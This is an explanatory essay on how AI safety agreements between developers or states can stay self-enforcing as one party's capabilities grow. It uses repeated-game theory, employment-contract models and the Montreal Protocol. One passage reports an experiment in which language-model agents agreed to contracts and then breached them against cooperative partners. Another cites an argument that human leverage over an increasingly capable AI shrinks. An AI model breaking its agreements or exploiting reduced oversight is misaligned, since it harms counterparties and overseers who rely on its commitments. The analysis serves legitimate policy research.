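# How AI safety agreements can hold when a party's capabilities or market position grows

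## What an agreement must offer a party that keeps growing

Under an AI safety agreement, companies or governments that develop advanced AI accept common limits on what they build and how they use it. The limits might cap the computing power used to train a model, forbid the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, or slow development until safety research catches up. Rival states have no higher authority to enforce such limits, and rival companies may have none that is willing to. The agreement then has to be self-enforcing, which means that its parties keep it out of their own interest. Economists use the term limited commitment when a party cannot bind itself now to keep a promise later. Growth makes this problem much harder to manage, because a developer that had much to gain from common rules when it signed may have better models and more customers than its partners a few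 years later, and may by then do better without the rules.

The parties bargain over a safety specification, which is a stated, checkable rule about what an AI system or its developer may do. The term comes from work on formal guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The verifier supplies either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does. One of the paper's examples is a rule that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Checking that rule requires formal definitions of harm and causation. A cap on training compute is a far cruder specification, but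 two rivals can more easily agree on whether one of them has broken it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled through collective deliberation. They add that technical solutions will not suffice unless developers adopt them globally. Developers also have a commercial reason to bargain. A strict rule takes time and money to follow, so a developer that adopts it alone loses business to rivals that do not. Two developers may each prefer a strict rule for both to no rule at all, but still refuse to follow it alone.

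### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

Suppose A and B have signed an agreement. B can later withdraw openly, as a state withdraws from a treaty, or it can remain a member, keep collecting the benefits, and secretly break the rules. Inspectors can catch a secret breach, but they can't stop a party from withdrawing.

B's outside option is what it would get by leaving the agreement openly. The participation constraint is met when B expects at least as much from staying in as from its outside option. The compliance constraint is met when B does at least as well by keeping the rules as by breaking them in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 model of restraint between countries, also treats participation and compliance as separate steps.

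Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, wrote both constraints as sums over time, and his example of an employer and a worker shows how they differ. The employer may refuse to deal with the worker at the start of any period but must honour the current period's terms. It therefore stays as long as its discounted profits from that date onward are not negative. The worker can take the wage and shirk. For the worker to comply, all future wages less the cost of effort must be worth at least this period's wage, kept without working, plus whatever the worker gets after the employer finds out. A party that cheats keeps the current benefits of membership until somebody notices, whereas it would lose them at once by leaving. An agreement can therefore offer enough to make a party stay but too little to make it comply. A and B, unlike Ray's employer, each face both constraints.

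In a small experiment reported in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. They treated the contract as a formal constraint on what the two parties jointly do. When the environment held little uncertainty, the agents agreed on terms that benefited both sides, but then breached them against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, depending on the setting. Instructions or institutional incentives against breach lowered that range to 2.8 to 13.1 percent, but also reduced earnings considerably. The contracts were short and neither side outgrew the other, so growth did not cause these breaches.

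### The test at every later date

For a party that grows, a good bargain on signing day proves little. The dynamic participation constraint imposes the participation constraint at every date of the agreement. For each party and every date t:

**Sum over all dates s from t onward of δ^(s−t) × [payoff inside(s) − payoff outside(s)] ≥ 0**

Here δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff today. A party's continuation value is the discounted sum of the payoffs it expects from a given date onward. The condition compares the party's continuation value inside the agreement with its continuation value outside. It uses a sum because a party that cannot return after leaving will accept a bad year for the sake of good years ahead. Good years in the past give it no reason to stay, so some agreements place a party's benefits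 late, which economists call backloading.

In this example, A and B's joint gain from the agreement is 20 a year, which they split evenly. Outside the agreement, A would get 6 every year. B would get 6 in year 0, and its outside option then grows by 10 percent a year. A party that leaves cannot return. The even split is a natural starting point because it matches the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes that solution as the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if talks failed. Since each would get 6 outside the agreement in year 0, each receives 6 plus half of the remaining 8, which is 10.

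If the split stays fixed, B leaves in year 6, when it can get 10.63 outside the agreement. The table shows what happens if A instead raises B's share just enough to keep B in.

| Year | B's outside option | B's share | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 7.99 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 9.66 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 6 | 10.63 | 10.63 | 9.37 |
| 7 | 11.69 | 11.69 | 8.31 |
| 8 | 12.86 | 12.86 | 7.14 |
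| 9 | 14.15 | no workable split | no workable split |

Under the fixed split, B leaves in year 6, even though the two developers get only 16.63 in total apart that year, compared with 20 together. A flexible share keeps the agreement going for three more years. In year 9, B would need 14.15 to stay, but A can get 6 alone and so will give up no more than 14. From then on the two get more apart than together, so no division can keep both in the agreement. If they renegotiated every year by Nash's rule, the agreement would still end in year 9, and A would give up more, and earlier, because B would take 10.30 in year 1 and 13.43 in year 8.

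The formula can be used to detect this weakness on the day of signing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fixed 10 a year forever is worth 100 to B, while an outside option that starts at 6 a year and grows by 10 percent a year is worth 600. A fixed-split agreement that A and B call permanent therefore fails the dynamic condition at year 0, even though B gains from signing it and staying for six years.

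If the joint gain also grows by 10 percent a year, the parties get 8 more together than apart in year 0, and the difference increases every year. A workable split therefore always exists, and an equal split of the growing total would work. If the joint gain grows at only 5 percent, the agreement lasts until year 24. B's growth is harmless as long as the value of the agreement keeps up with what B could do alone. A specification whose benefits stay flat while its members' capabilities multiply is at risk of failing, however fairly the parties divided the gains at the start.

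### Whether A would sign, knowing the date

On these numbers, A should sign even if it knows that B will be gone in year 6. For six years A gets 4 a year more than the 6 it would get alone, and then it goes back to 6. A flexible share adds three years, in which A gets a further 3.37, 2.31 and 1.14.

That answer depends on the agreement leaving A's outside option intact. Suppose that A loses ground by holding back for six years and can get only 2 a year once B has gone. Signing now gives A 4 a year more for six years, then 4 a year less forever after. A signs only if its discount factor is below about 0.89, meaning it discounts the future at more than 12 percent a year, and refuses if it is more patient than that. Mohseni also draws on a grimmer version of this point from the theory of conflict, that a party in decline may prefer to act while it still can.

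A known end date also undermines compliance. In year 5, the last before B leaves, B has no future benefits from the agreement to lose, so it is tempted by any gain from cheating. If A expects this, and would do better alone than as the victim, it withdraws before year 5. Year 4 is then the last year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to signing. The classic case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, explain that when the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. They also report that both anecdotal and experimental evidence suggest players cooperate when there are many rounds, and they prove that a small doubt about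 the other side's rationality can sustain cooperation. So the argument is probably too strong as a prediction that nobody would sign, but it does give reason to worry about cheating or withdrawal in the final years.

The flexible share has a related defect. From year 6 onward B gets exactly its outside option, so it would lose nothing if expelled, and even the smallest gain would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. To secure compliance as well as membership, A must give B more than the table shows, and A has less and less to give. Repeated renewal might help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) mentions that it could make agreement easier because a longer future supports cooperation, though the paper does not solve its game for repeated renewals.

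### How far patience carries

When no one can enforce an agreement, the usual hope is that repeated dealings will keep the parties compliant. A party complies as long as its gain from cheating now is no larger than the discounted loss it suffers once the others find out and respond. The less it cares about the future, the more it discounts that loss and the less the loss deters it.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) calculates how much weight, δ, a firm must give the next period's profit relative to this period's for cooperation to hold. The paper was written for the European Commission about firms that keep prices high without a written agreement. The Commission would like to prevent that kind of cooperation, but the same calculation applies to a safety agreement. Suppose two firms split a profit π equally, so each earns π/2 per period. A firm that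 undercuts the other takes all of π once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Cooperating is worth (π/2)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth π, so cooperation holds when δ is at least 1/2. Below that threshold, firms cannot sustain any agreed price above cost. With n equal firms the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three firms, because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting.

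The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in an infinitely repeated game between two sufficiently patient players, any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it is an equilibrium outcome. (With more players, the theorem needs an extra technical condition.) This would be very good news for safety agreements if the parties kept repeating one fixed game. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes this assumption as players facing the same decision in the same environment, with only the history growing. But B faces a different decision in year 8 than in year 0.

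In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with lower costs than its rival has a better outside option, since it can earn money even in a price war. If its cost advantage exceeds half its profit margin at the agreed price, it refuses an equal split, however patient it is, because it would earn more in the price war.

Growth can also increase the gain from cheating without changing the outside option. A developer with ten times the computing power can turn a month of secret work into a much bigger lead. The closest parallel in the pricing model is a boom, when a firm that cheats at peak demand makes an unusually large profit and is punished later, when demand is ordinary. If demand swings at random by 50 percent either way, the patience threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

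Punishment also hurts a stronger party less. Let γ measure the low-cost firm's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for the point at which it rejects an equal split. Its patience threshold is 1/(2 − γ), or 0.67 when γ is 0.5. A larger market share gives it more to lose, but lowers the threshold only to 0.57, because the high-cost firm must keep enough of the market to keep to the agreement too. Mohseni similarly argues that as an AI becomes more capable, a given cost that humans can impose on it becomes a smaller fraction of its output. The same arithmetic applies when neither party is human. A penalty of 5 a year takes half the earnings of a developer that earns 10, but only 0.5% of the earnings of one that earns 1,000.

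Growth that all parties share, by contrast, can make an agreement easier to sustain. If the market grows at rate g, the patience threshold falls to 1/(2(1 + g)), about 0.45 at 10 percent, because future profits are larger than today's. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that growing markets also attract new firms, which can undo the benefit. Innovation makes an agreement harder to sustain. If in each period there is a probability ρ that one firm makes a breakthrough and drives the other out, the threshold is 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.2 it is 0.63, and at 0.5 it reaches 1, where no degree of patience is enough. Frontier AI has both a fast-growing market and the prospect of decisive breakthroughs, and it is hard to say in general which has the larger effect.

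Theorists have extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, in which players' actions can change the game they play next. According to *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), these extensions hold under various added assumptions, and games in which actions have irreversible effects deserve study in their own right. An AI lead that a rival can never close would be an irreversible effect.

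### A model with growing developers

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a game that changes over time. Two AI firms choose at each moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The firms are pacing when both advance along the safety threshold and racing when both go at full speed.

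The paper's most relevant result has the same form as the dynamic condition. When mutual racing is a credible threat, two firms that both start at the safety threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers pacing to racing at every later level of capability. The firms' profit functions may differ, so one may profit more than the other from the same advance. If even one firm would prefer racing to pacing at some distant capability level, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium today.

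In the model's main version, profits grow exponentially with capability, so the comparison between pacing and racing is the same at every capability level. The outcome then depends on how dangerous the race is. In one illustration, the firms can sustain pacing once an index of the danger reaches 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. At 0.9 both are possible, and both firms prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Restraint is more profitable than racing only if the other firm responds to it, so an agreement is still useful. Patience also favors pacing if the danger increases as capability gets further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse risks late in a race. The parameters are illustrative rather than estimated, so the model cannot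 establish whether today's firms are above or below the cutoff.

All of this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide internal models for a fixed time before deployment. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and the delay is one year, a firm that races in secret gains half a year of full-speed development before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races. At high levels of danger, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. At intermediate levels, they can do so only if the delay is shorter than some critical length, and at low levels they cannot, however short the delay.

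A breakout is a secret advance meant to gain a lead that the other parties cannot respond to in time. A compliant party's response window is the time it has to act before the breakout succeeds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the firms and track their unreleased models could shorten or remove the delay before other parties learn of an advance.

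## Employment contracts that survive rising outside offers

Economists have studied the employment contract more closely than any other agreement with a party whose outside option grows. When a worker gains skills or the labour market tightens, other firms begin to offer more than the current wage. The employer cannot force the worker to stay, so it must set wages over time so that the worker never wants to leave. A faced the same problem with B in the two-developer example, but the research on wages goes further by covering when to pay as well as how much.

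### Three years of rising offers

Suppose other firms would pay a worker 4 in year one, 6 in year two and 8 in year three, and nobody discounts the future. A firm that offers a flat wage of 6 matches the outside total of 18, so the worker has no reason to refuse. But after a year, the worker would earn 12 by staying and 14 by leaving, and so leaves. The firm can prevent this at no extra cost by paying 2, 6 and 10 instead.

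| Start of year | Outside offer | Left to earn outside | Left to earn at a flat 6 | Left to earn at 2, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

In this arrangement, called backloading, the worker earns 2 less than the outside offer in year one and gets it back in year three. A worker who discounts the future will want interest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the final wage has to be 10.47 before the worker will sign.

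Backloaded wages work only if the worker can trust the firm to pay them. Say the worker produces 9 a year and the firm earns nothing without the worker. Under wages of 2, 6 and 10, the firm makes 7, then 3, then loses 1. Its three-year total is 9, the same as under a flat wage of 6, but at the start of year three it would do better to dismiss the worker. A worker who foresees this expects 2, 6 and then an outside wage of 8, which adds up to only 16, and doesn't sign.

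If the firm can't be trusted, the final wage cannot exceed 9. Wages of 3, 6 and 9 still work, since at the start of the three years the worker can expect 18, 15 and 9 in remaining wages, and the firm can expect 9, 3 and 0 in remaining profit. The amount of pay the firm can credibly defer depends on how much more the worker produces in the last year than they could earn elsewhere, which is only 1 here.

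These wages stop the worker from quitting, but in year three the worker could still take the money and do no work. *Models of Wage Dynamics* (Mukoyama, 2005) addresses this with a simplified version of Edward Lazear's 1979 model. The worker's output is constant, and the outside wage rises until it equals that output, at which point the job should end. The firm always detects cheating and fires the worker for it. To prevent cheating, the worker's remaining pay must at every date be worth at least as much as the remaining outside wages plus the gain from cheating. Pay therefore starts below output and ends above it. By the last date, the worker wants to stay on at the final wage but the firm wants the worker to leave, which is how Lazear explained mandatory retirement.

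The firm can also pay part of the reward as a pension, which helps when the end date is known. If shirking in year three is worth 3 to the worker, a pension of 3 that the worker loses by shirking removes the temptation, and the agreement no longer unravels from the final year back to signing. The worker has to be sure that the firm will pay the pension once it has nothing more to gain.

### When only the worker can leave

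Harris and Holmstrom (1982), in *A Theory of Wage Dynamics*, studied a firm bound by its promises and a worker free to leave. Neither knows at first how productive the worker is, and both learn from the worker's output. The firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average profit. The worker is risk-averse, preferring a steady income to a fluctuating one with the same average, and in Mukoyama's version can neither borrow nor save. Firms compete for workers, so a firm expects to break even on each new contract. Harris and Holmstrom showed that under the resulting contract, wages never fall, and they rise only when the worker's market value exceeds the current wage.

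Suppose a contract included a wage cut next year. The firm could instead pay slightly less this year and slightly more next year. The worker would accept slightly less in total for the steadier income, so the firm would spend less, and the higher later wage would give the worker more reason to stay. A contract with a planned cut is therefore never the best available. Smoothing away a planned rise, however, would mean paying less just when another firm is offering more.

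Mukoyama solves a two-period case, illustrated here with simple numbers. A new worker's expected output is 8, but after a year half of the workers prove to be worth 12 and the other half 4. Paying everyone 8 in both years would fully insure them, but the more productive workers would leave for 12 after the first year. The best contract that keeps them pays everyone 6.67 in year one, then 12 to the more productive workers and 6.67 to the less productive ones in year two. The firm breaks even because it keeps 1.33 from each worker in year one and loses 2.67 on half of them in year two.

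The 1.33 is an insurance premium, and the firm has to collect it early because the lucky workers would leave rather than pay it later. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007), a survey of the field, uses this to explain how a firm can insure workers who can quit at any moment and start a similar contract elsewhere. The insurance is possible if workers accept being paid less than they produce at the start.

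The evidence for this pattern is good. Thomas and Worrall report a 1991 test by Beaudry and DiNardo on US data. Beaudry and DiNardo reasoned that if contracts bind firms but not workers, a worker's wage should depend on the lowest unemployment rate since that worker was hired, because that is when outside offers were best. When that lowest rate was one percentage point lower, wages were 3 to 8 percent higher. The current rate and the rate at hiring mattered much less. Later studies confirmed that the lowest rate matters, although some found that the current rate does too.

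In an AI agreement built this way, a developer with one very strong year would get better terms and keep them after its advantage was gone. The bound party would bear the whole loss, as the firm does when it pays 6.67 for work worth 4. No one could hold either of two rival states to that role.

### When either side can leave

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, dropped the assumption that the firm is bound. Either side can renege at no cost and trade labour at a market wage that varies randomly. As their later survey explains, a party that reneges can trade only at the market wage from then on, because nobody will sign a longer contract with it. The firm is again risk-neutral and the worker risk-averse.

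Each state of the market then has a range of wages that an efficient contract can pay without either side leaving. The wage stays the same if it is inside the range and otherwise moves to the nearest edge. Suppose the range is 5 to 8 in an ordinary year, 7 to 10 in a boom and 3 to 5 in a slump. A worker on 6 gets a rise to 7 in a boom and keeps it when ordinary conditions return. A slump then brings the wage down to 5, where it remains through the next ordinary year. Two workers doing the same job in the same ordinary year may therefore earn different wages if they have been through different booms and slumps.

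The wage moves as little as possible, for the same reason that it never falls in Harris and Holmstrom's model. If the firm raised the wage by more than the outside offer required, it could save money by trimming the rise and paying a little more beforehand, and the worker would prefer the steadier income. The contract ends when no wage can keep both sides in it.

The evidence is weaker for the firm's side of this model, in which workers give back some of their gains when their bargaining position weakens. In data on Italian manufacturing workers, Macis found that wages responded to both the lowest and the highest unemployment rates since hiring, as the model predicts if firms can also threaten to leave. The survey cites US and British studies that found little sign of this. Even in the Italian data, small further rises in unemployment did not lower wages in cases where the model predicts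 they would.

In the two-developer example, A followed the smallest-step rule by raising B's share just enough to keep B in the agreement. That rule is best in the wage model because the worker dislikes fluctuations. A large company or a state may care much more about the total it receives than about a smooth path. The parties can then time payments to give it a reason to comply, which the smallest step did not give B.

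### How later rewards buy compliance

Ray studied how timing can deter cheating. In his general model, an agent who can cheat takes the worker's place, and a principal takes the employer's. He called an agreement efficient if no other self-enforcing agreement would make the agent better off while leaving the principal at least as well off. His main theorem is that after finitely many dates, every efficient agreement reaches the continuation that is best for the agent, however weak the agent's bargaining position was at the start.

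The proof starts with an employer that still expects to profit from next year onward. The employer can promise the worker a little more of that profit and still be willing to continue. The worker then has more to lose, and so can be trusted with more work this year. Because the temptation to shirk had kept the work below its best level, the extra work is worth more than the effort it takes, and both can gain. The original agreement was therefore not efficient. The same argument applies as long as the employer has any future profit to promise away, so an efficient agreement must reach a date when the employer has none.

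When the parties can transfer money freely and the worker's payoff in any period has a floor, Ray's agreements have two phases. In the early phase, the worker stays at the floor and the employer's yearly profit grows. In the mature phase, the worker receives the entire surplus and the employer just breaks even. Bargaining power at signing affects only how long the early phase lasts. If the parties are patient enough that the temptation to break the agreement disappears, the surplus doesn't have to shift toward the worker, and other ways of dividing it can last.

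Ray's employment example also gives the amount of work that the mature phase can support. The worker puts in h hours, produces h, receives a wage of h and bears an effort cost e(h). A worker who shirks keeps h once and gets the outside payoff v in every later period. Complying is at least as good when

**δh − e(h) ≥ δv**

Take an effort cost of h²/200, so that the best level of work is 100 hours, and a fairly low discount factor of 0.6. The worker will put in the full 100 hours as long as v is no more than 16.7. At a v of 25 the most the employer can rely on is 84.5 hours, and at 30 it is 60. Above 30 no agreement works at all. Yet at 30 a worker who complies still nets 42 a period, well above the outside payoff. (Ray keeps v fixed, so these figures compare separate contracts, not one worker whose prospects improve.)

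In an AI agreement, h can represent the strictness of the safety specification. A developer whose outside option improves will start to cheat on a strict rule well before it wants to leave the agreement. The other parties may be able to keep the developer compliant for longer by loosening the rule, but that is a poor outcome if the rule was meant to prevent a disaster.

### When both sides contribute

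Developers may also agree to work together, for instance on safety tests that both will use. *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) models two risk-neutral parties who each invest in a joint project in every period. Each sees what the other invests and can seize part of the output. They discount the future equally and cannot borrow. If either seizes output, cooperation never resumes.

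When one party invests more in a joint project, the other can seize more. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it usually leads to too little investment. Suppose a developer contributes better testing tools to the project. Its partner would now gain more by leaving with the tools, so the partner must receive more to stay, and there may not be enough left to compensate the developer.

Thomas and Worrall found that backloading still helps, but for at most one of the two parties, because the party giving up future benefits may be tempted to leave later. The party whose rewards come late may also overinvest early on. Its current consumption is already zero, so extra investment is the only way left to move more of its benefits into the future. After a finite time, the relationship settles into the pattern with the highest joint payoff the two can sustain. Either both invest efficiently,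 or both underinvest and each is on the verge of reneging.

Deferring everyone's rewards therefore cannot solve the problem if either developer might outgrow the agreement. When they sign, the developers would have to guess which of them is more likely to need an incentive to stay, and AI companies have overtaken one another often enough to make that hard.

The settled pattern is only partly reassuring, because the 2010 model assumes that outside conditions move among a finite set of states, each of which can recur. A party that is strong today will therefore be weaker again at some point. Ray's environment does not change at all. Of the models here, only Lazear's has an outside option that rises steadily, and in his model the contract ends when that option catches up with what the worker produces. A developer whose capabilities keep compounding is closer to Lazear's worker than to the parties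 in the other models.

### Which rewards a developer could receive late

A good late reward becomes more valuable over time, stops when the developer leaves and is of little use to a developer that has left. Market access meets these criteria well. A government could let developers sell to its public agencies, or to its whole market, only while they keep to the specification. A developer with better models would sell more, so the reward would grow along with the outside option it has to match. Granting access costs the government little. But the government might be unwilling to withdraw access, and the developer would know this, because shutting out a developer also hurts the hospitals and ministries that have come to depend on its systems.

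Revenue shares are more flexible. Members could pay a fraction of their sales into a common pool and distribute the pool by a schedule that favours long-standing compliance. Money also satisfies one of Ray's technical conditions, that a payment must not raise the agent's payoff from defaulting by more than it raises the payoff from staying. He conjectures that his results generally fail without this condition.

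Compute is likely to violate that condition. A developer that receives chips can take them when it leaves and train whatever it likes. Access to a data centre that someone else runs is safer, since the operator can cut it off, but the developer still keeps the models it has trained there.

Votes on later rules give a party a reason to stay, because they are worth nothing to a party that has left. Members could give a developer more voting weight for each year of verified compliance. This would cost no money, but it could make the agreement less safe. Ray's theorem implies that an efficient agreement shifts over time in favor of the party most tempted to break it. If members reward that party with votes, it ends up with the greatest say over the specification. The theorem considers only the parties' payoffs, not the interests of the people the specification is meant to protect. A safety agreement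 should therefore reward parties with something other than influence over the safety rules, or keep the core rules outside the vote.

A developer under pressure to show quick returns may not value any of these rewards enough. Ray notes that other work on repeated games favours rewarding the less patient party early, which conflicts with backloading. He does not settle which effect is stronger.

### Who could be trusted to pay

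A rival developer is a poor choice of payer. If B outgrows A, the promised payments are largest when A's market share is smallest. A is then in the position of the firm that loses 1 in year three, and will be tempted to stop paying even if it gained from the agreement as a whole.

Ray considers what makes such a promise credible. An employer that can replace a worker at no cost has no reason to honour a contract that has become expensive. The promise becomes credible if finding a replacement is costly, or if future workers can see how the employer treated earlier ones and refuse to work for it if it cheated. A government that regulates many developers meets the second condition better than a company with a single partner, since breaking its word to one developer would warn the rest. A later government may care less about that reputation. Parties in the same country could also use an ordinary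 contract. A court might be unable to judge whether a developer met a safety specification, but it could still order another company to pay a revenue share that was due. The paying company would then be in a similar position to the firm in Harris and Holmstrom's model, which is bound by its contract.

Frequent renegotiation undermines all of this. Ray points out that if the parties bargain afresh every period with the same relative strength, the drift in the agent's favor disappears, because each new bargain cancels the promises made in the last. Any AI agreement will need regular review, because nobody can write a specification today that will suit the models of five years from now. The parties would have to let the review change the technical rules but not the rewards members have already earned.

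In one extension of Ray's model, an agent who defaults can find a new partner who knows nothing of its past. The agent loses little by defaulting if new partners offer their best terms at once, but it loses more if every relationship begins with years of poor terms, because it has to go through them again. A developer expelled from one group of countries would therefore lose much less if a competing group were eager to admit it on full terms.

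### When the developer outgrows the payment

Some rewards improve the recipient's outside options. Suppose that the firm in the three-year example also trains the worker in year one, and that the training raises the year-three outside offer from 8 to 11. At the start of year two, the worker can earn 16 by staying or 17 by leaving, and so leaves. The firm cannot profitably pay 11 in year three for output of 9. But if the training also raises the worker's output at the firm to 12, any final wage between 11 and 12 gives both parties reason to continue. Sharing technology with a developer is therefore safe only to the extent that the technology is worth as much inside the agreement as outside.

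An outside option may also outgrow the joint gain even when the reward does nothing to raise it, as B's did in year 9. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, worked out which employment terms are self-enforcing when no court can verify the worker's performance. Their basic requirement is that the firm and the worker together gain enough more by continuing than by separating. If the example had a fourth and final year in which the worker could earn 10 elsewhere but still produced 9 at the firm, no wage for that year would keep both in the contract.

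A penalty for quitting can keep the worker a while longer. If leaving costs 2, the worker will stay for 8, which the firm can afford. But the two still get 1 less in total by staying together than by parting. The worker can therefore offer the firm 1.5 to waive the penalty, which leaves the worker with 8.5 instead of 8 and the firm with 1.5 instead of 1. Thomas and Worrall's survey describes the same outcome, in which the two sides agree to end a contract that neither would have broken alone.

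This is a good result in a labour market, since the worker moves to where the work is worth more. Two AI developers could dissolve a safety agreement in the same way, and both would be better off. But the people exposed to their systems would have no say, unless the penalty were owed to a third party whose consent was needed to waive it.

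## How the Montreal Protocol kept fast-growing economies inside

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam. No court could make a state join or stay, and developing countries that expected to use far more CFCs had good reason to stay out. Even so, every country is now a member.

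### Why large coalitions fall apart

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that treaties can usually achieve little when no third party enforces them. He developed the theory in a book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He defines a treaty as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows how demanding this is with an example of five countries, each deciding whether to cut its pollution. A cut costs the country 4 and benefits every country, including itself, by 3. A country that cuts alone loses 1, but if all five cut, each gains 15 minus 4, or 11.

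Only two countries sign. Each gets a net 2, and neither leaves, because the other would then stop cutting and both would get nothing. A third country already gets 6 from their cuts without making any itself. If it joined, it would get 9 but lose 4 by making its own cuts, which leaves 5, so it stays out.

The table shows what happens in the same model if cutting becomes more expensive.

| Cost of a cut | Total gain if all five cut | Countries that sign | Total gain achieved |
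|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 2 | 22 |
| 8 | 35 | 3 | 21 |
| 11 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In this model, a treaty grows until it has just enough members to make cutting worthwhile for them. At that size, one departure would end the treaty, so nobody leaves. When cuts are cheap, two members are enough, and the other three benefit without cutting. All five sign only when cuts are so expensive that they gain little by cooperating.

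The result is similar when countries also choose how much to cut. Barrett (1995) works through a case with ten countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Full cooperation would raise their total benefit from 38,000 to 200,000, but a stable treaty has only three members and raises it to 57,200.

### Punishments that nobody would carry out

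In theory, repeated dealings could solve this. Suppose all ten countries in the example threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. The FAO report calculates that this threat prevents cheating as long as each country gives the next period's payoff at least half the weight of this period's. That threshold is the same for any number of countries.

Endless punishment hurts the countries that impose it. Once a country has cheated, all of them would do better to forgive it and start again. They can negotiate an agreement to do so, and a country that expects forgiveness has no reason to fear punishment. Barrett therefore requires a punishment to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the punishers must prefer carrying it out to letting the cheater off.

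A milder punishment might pass this test. The cheater has to make amends by cutting for one period while the others do not. In the five-country example, each punisher then gets 3 from the cheater's cut and pays nothing. If a cut costs 4, forgiving the cheater at once would give each of them 11, so they forgive. If a cut costs 14, forgiveness would give them only 1, and they punish. When a cut is worth b to every country and costs c, full cooperation among N patient countries survives renegotiation only if

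**N ≤ 1 + c/b**

The limit is 2 countries when the cost is 4, and 5 countries when it is 14, as in the table. Barrett also proves that no other punishment within this model can do better. Two patient countries can always sustain full cooperation, but three may not be able to.

He also concludes that a threat strong enough to stop countries from leaving should be enough to stop them from cheating, because the most harm a member can do by breaking the rules is to behave as if it had left. This holds only if cheating is as easy to detect as leaving.

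### How the negotiators changed the payoffs

The Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join that had nothing to do with the ozone layer. Members may not trade CFCs, or products that contain them, with non-members. Suppose, in the five-country example with a cost of 4, that an outsider loses 1 in trade for every member. Once two countries have joined, a third gets 4 outside and 5 inside, so it joins. The fourth then gets 6 outside and 8 inside, and the fifth gets 8 outside and 11 inside, so all five join.

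If trade with each member were worth only 0.25, an outsider would not join until four others had. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes this as a coordination problem, in which each country wants to be a member if enough others are.

Members had their own reasons to carry out the threat of trade restrictions. Without the restrictions, CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a shift called leakage, and members would have lost business without doing much for the ozone layer. Members could prevent leakage by shutting out the outsiders' goods, so they had no reason to negotiate the restrictions away. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the threat was enough and that members never had to impose the restrictions. When Russia later warned that it would miss its obligations, the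 other parties hinted at restricting its trade, and that also worked.

The negotiators had also planned to ban trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts found the ban unworkable, and the parties dropped it.

Developing countries had ten more years than rich countries to make the cuts, but had to reach the same end point. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries paid developing countries' added costs of switching to substitutes. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The payments also made the threat of trade restrictions look fairer, since it would otherwise have forced poor countries to pay for solving a problem that mattered more to others.

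### China and India

In 1987, the treaty offered China and India extra time to comply but no money. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Joining would have meant giving up a cheap chemical and depending on Western companies for the replacements. Both countries stayed out because, even with the trade restrictions already in the treaty, joining was worse for them than not joining.

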